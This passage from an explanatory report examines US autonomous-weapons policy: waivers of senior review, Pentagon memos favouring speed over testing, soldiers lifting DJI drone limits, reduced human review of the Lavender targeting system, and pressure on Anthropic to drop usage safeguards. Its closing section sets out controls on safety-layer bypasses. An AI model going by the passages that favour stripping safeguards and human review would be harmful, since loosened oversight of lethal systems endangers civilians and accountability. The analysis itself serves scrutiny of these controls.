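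Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole. People outside the Pentagon can't easily tell how often officials use it. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to require one, or officials had granted waivers. The spokesperson's statement is also seven years old, so it reveals little about the drones the Pentagon has bought since.

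The Pentagon is now rewriting the directive. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the department 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Counted from the signature, the deadline was 3 September. Officials were still working on the revision later that month, according to a Washington Post article relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The January 2023 text therefore appears to have remained in force into the autumn, but the waiver clause could change at short notice.

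### Waiving a test and disabling a layer

Waiving tests of a safety layer and switching the layer off reduce protection in different ways. If the Pentagon sends a drone to the front before finishing tests of its collision-avoidance layer, the layer is on and may work perfectly, but nobody knows how well it works. If a crew switches off a fully tested layer on another drone, that drone loses a layer whose performance is known.

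Waiving a test can also affect many machines at once, whereas a crew that switches off a safety layer affects only its own machine and can reverse the decision in seconds. If one design in five has a serious hidden flaw, skipping the test on five designs will on average put one flawed design into service, and every unit that receives it will have the flaw.

A waiver and an off switch can together leave an untested primary controller running without its safety layer, a combination that no safety case covers. An official may waive the test of a neural network, relying on the safety layer to catch its mistakes, and the crew may then switch off the layer, assuming that somebody has tested the network. Uber's test car in Tempe lost several safeguards in much the same way.

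The directive requires engineers to test any change made after the initial operational tests to make sure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. When the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation requires it, they must also test each new or revised operating state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system. That rule addresses the kind of mode change that led a Patriot battery to kill Lieutenant White in 2003.

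### The officials' case for speed

Officials argue that people also die when approval is slow, and that those responsible for the delay seldom have to account for the deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this argument to weapons that shoot down or disable drones. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 5 November 2026 in which Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction". He wrote that the department would not let its own restrictions delay its defence against drones. The memo followed a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases.

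The department's press release on the memo's first version appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It lists several ways of saving time:

- Officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions.
- They should grant interim or conditional approval when tests support a low or manageable risk.
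- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the person who made the request will notify Hegseth's office.

The department adds that the memo doesn't change the rules for operating these weapons or authorise compromises to public safety. Most of the list is also good engineering practice. If nothing relevant has changed, the earlier evidence still holds, so repeating a review only uses up time. But it is hard to decide what counts as a material change. The Patriot batteries of 2003, for example, had the same equipment and purpose as before but faced a different enemy.

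The argument for speed can be strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose drone attacks on a base kill 10 people a month and a new defensive weapon would halve the deaths. Delaying its use for a six-month test would then lead to 30 deaths that the weapon could have prevented. Suppose also that one design in five has a hidden flaw that would kill two people on its own side each month, and that units would take a year to discover it. Skipping the test would cause 4.8 deaths on average, so commanders should skip it. But if half of all designs had such a flaw, and it killed six people a month, skipping the test would cause 36 deaths on average, more than the 30 it would prevent.

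The answer depends on how often new designs are flawed, how much harm the flaws do, and how quickly somebody notices them in service. Officials learn the first two mainly by testing. Careful records are more valuable when equipment is fielded quickly. If units in the original example recorded malfunctions well enough to find the flaw in three months, the average loss from skipping the test would fall from 4.8 lives to 1.2.

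The "risk of inaction" record could correct a bias toward caution, since an official who approves a dangerous weapon may face an inquiry, while nobody investigates one who delays a useful weapon by six months. But if the record covers only delays and denials, it may create the opposite bias, because an official would know that refusing a doubtful request puts her name in a report and approving it doesn't. A fairer record would also include accidents with weapons that officials approved early.

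Some of the resistance to the senior review came from confusion. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department saw the original 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, and the 2023 update was meant to clarify it. If misunderstanding is the main problem, clearer wording would save time without removing any protection.

### Pressure on testing and review

The Pentagon's 2019 instruction on urgent acquisition covers equipment that troops need within two years, and often much sooner. About a year after the equipment enters service, an official must recommend whether to keep it, move it into a regular programme or withdraw it. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 has no similar review requirement.

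In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half of its previous staff. He said a review had found redundant work there. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee important programmes. The directive depends heavily on this office, whose director decides which data the services must collect after the initial tests and which new operating states they must test. The cut could leave fewer people to enforce the directive even if its text stays the same.

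Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treated testing and certification, along with contracting and data-sharing rules, as possible obstacles to rapid deployment. In it, he argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, and he allowed officials to waive requirements not set by statute. He also told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

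Hegseth announced plans for a new autonomous weapons command on 30 September 2026, and a project called Agincourt is to have it operating by 1 October 2027. A memo from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, sets a series of target dates before then. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

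West and Strasiser also promise to rely on evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter of 19 October: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." This should help to identify drones that fail to reach their targets, but it is less suited to judging a safety layer. In a competition lasting a few days, a drone without the layer may fly faster and complete more attacks without having the rare accident that the layer would have prevented. Unless the judges create dangerous situations, the results will favour removing the layer.

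Congress may also change who does the testing. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give that command its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers working alongside the drone units would understand their needs and could work quickly, but they would report to a commander whose success depends on getting drones into service.

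Critics in Congress want firmer limits. Some Democrats worry that the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill, then still a proposal, that would keep humans in charge of lethal force. Neither the officials nor their critics have published data on how many accidents the reviews prevent or how many deaths the delays cause.

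### Drones and targeting software in current wars

Commercial drones in Ukraine are the best-known example of soldiers removing built-in limits. The Chinese manufacturer DJI has long used software to restrict where and how high its drones can fly, mainly to keep them away from other aircraft. Press reports describe soldiers on both sides flying DJI drones with altered software that lifts some of these limits. Much of the information comes from the soldiers and the software's suppliers, who are well placed to know that the practice exists but have reasons to exaggerate its scale. In April 2022, DJI said it deplored any use of its products to cause harm, and it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine.

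Limits that had become too conservative, rather than false alarms, explain this case. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when the invasion began, so keeping drones away from its airports mostly prevented flights that no longer endangered airliners. Lifting the limits therefore probably removed little protection at the front, although military helicopters still fly there. The danger would be greater if somebody later flew the same drones near a working airport.

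The best-known allegation about targeting software concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for attack. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking each target, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. They also said commanders had raised the number of civilians they were willing to kill in a strike on a junior militant. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

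If the officers' accounts are accurate, the software ran as designed while people weakened two safeguards around it. They limited human review to 20 seconds, which removed much of the protection it offers, and they widened a threshold by raising the number of acceptable deaths. The six officers had first-hand knowledge, but outsiders can't check their accounts or see the army's records, and six people can't establish how every unit behaved.

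Written American doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. The Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but these also raise serious moral and legal dilemmas.

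This would change the human's role from primary controller to monitor. Doing nothing would no longer prevent an attack. The person would have to notice an error and intervene in time, which the operator of Uber's car failed to do. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That statement is about current practice, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, which describes possible future practice.

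The same report mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The report gives no evidence that targeting software or a loosened limit caused the strike.

The Pentagon has also tried to remove limits set by a supplier. In February and March 2026 it took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. These safeguards restrict what a customer may use a model for, whereas a runtime safety layer detects danger during operation. A commander may dislike both because someone outside the battle has decided in advance what he can do. But false alarms played no part in the published dispute, so better monitors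 wouldn't have settled it.

### Ways of controlling a bypass

Officials and designers have several ways to keep a bypass from becoming permanent or spreading beyond the situation that justified it, and American rules require some of them.

| Control | What existing rules and guidance contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority | The deputy secretary of defense grants waivers of the senior review, and MIL-STD-882E links each level of risk to an official | Required |
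| Time limit | Officials may make counter-drone approvals time-bound, but a waiver under Directive 3000.09 has no end date | Optional for counter-drone weapons |
| Logging | The services collect data after initial tests as the test director requires, and officials record delayed or refused counter-drone requests | Partly required, with no specific rule in the directive for a log of each bypass |
| Automatic re-arming | Closing an equipment cover should restore an interlock that a technician has bypassed for maintenance | Guidance only |
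| Modes verified in advance | Engineers test new or revised operating states when the test director requires it | Required for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |

Naming an authority works well for decisions about buying and fielding weapons, where a few days rarely matter, but not for a crew like the one that shot down the Tornado, which had about a minute. A senior officer would have to decide beforehand which overrides such crews may use and when.

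A time limit on an override restores protection when people forget to. Suppose a ship's crew uses a battleshort for a two-hour battle and forgets to turn it off one time in five. If a forgotten battleshort stays on for the remaining 30 days of the patrol, the equipment runs unprotected for an average of 144 additional hours. If a timer resets the battleshort at the end of each four-hour watch, the average is less than one hour. But a timer could also restore the trip during an attack. It would be safer to warn the crew before the reset and let them extend the override, or to reset the battleshort when the ship returns to port.

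The handbook's automatic re-arming avoids this problem because it depends on an event. A technician who needs the power on while a cabinet is open can bypass the interlock, and closing the door restores it. An aircraft could return from a less protective mode to the normal one when it climbs away from a low-level attack. After the Togiak crash, civilian accident investigators recommended an end to indefinite inhibition, but only for civil terrain warnings.

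Logging is the only control on the list that would show how often people use the others, though it doesn't protect the crew at the time. Commanders would have to decide whether to use the logs for discipline. A captain who expects to defend every override before a board may hesitate to use one when his gun motor overheats under fire. A military log could be anonymous, like the airlines' terrain-warning records, but it would still have to stay secret.

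Verifying less protective modes in advance, such as the F-16's "min" setting, preserves the most evidence. It also gives commanders less reason to improvise. The drawback is more testing, since a weapon with three independent two-position settings has eight possible modes and 56 changes from one mode to another. Engineers can reduce that number by blocking combinations that nobody needs, such as automatic firing while the launcher is on standby.

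International rules on these controls are still proposals. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian delegates secured changes to a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, according to Adevărul. The changes removed requirements that such weapons work predictably and that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules would lead to more civilian harm and less accountability. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not comment.
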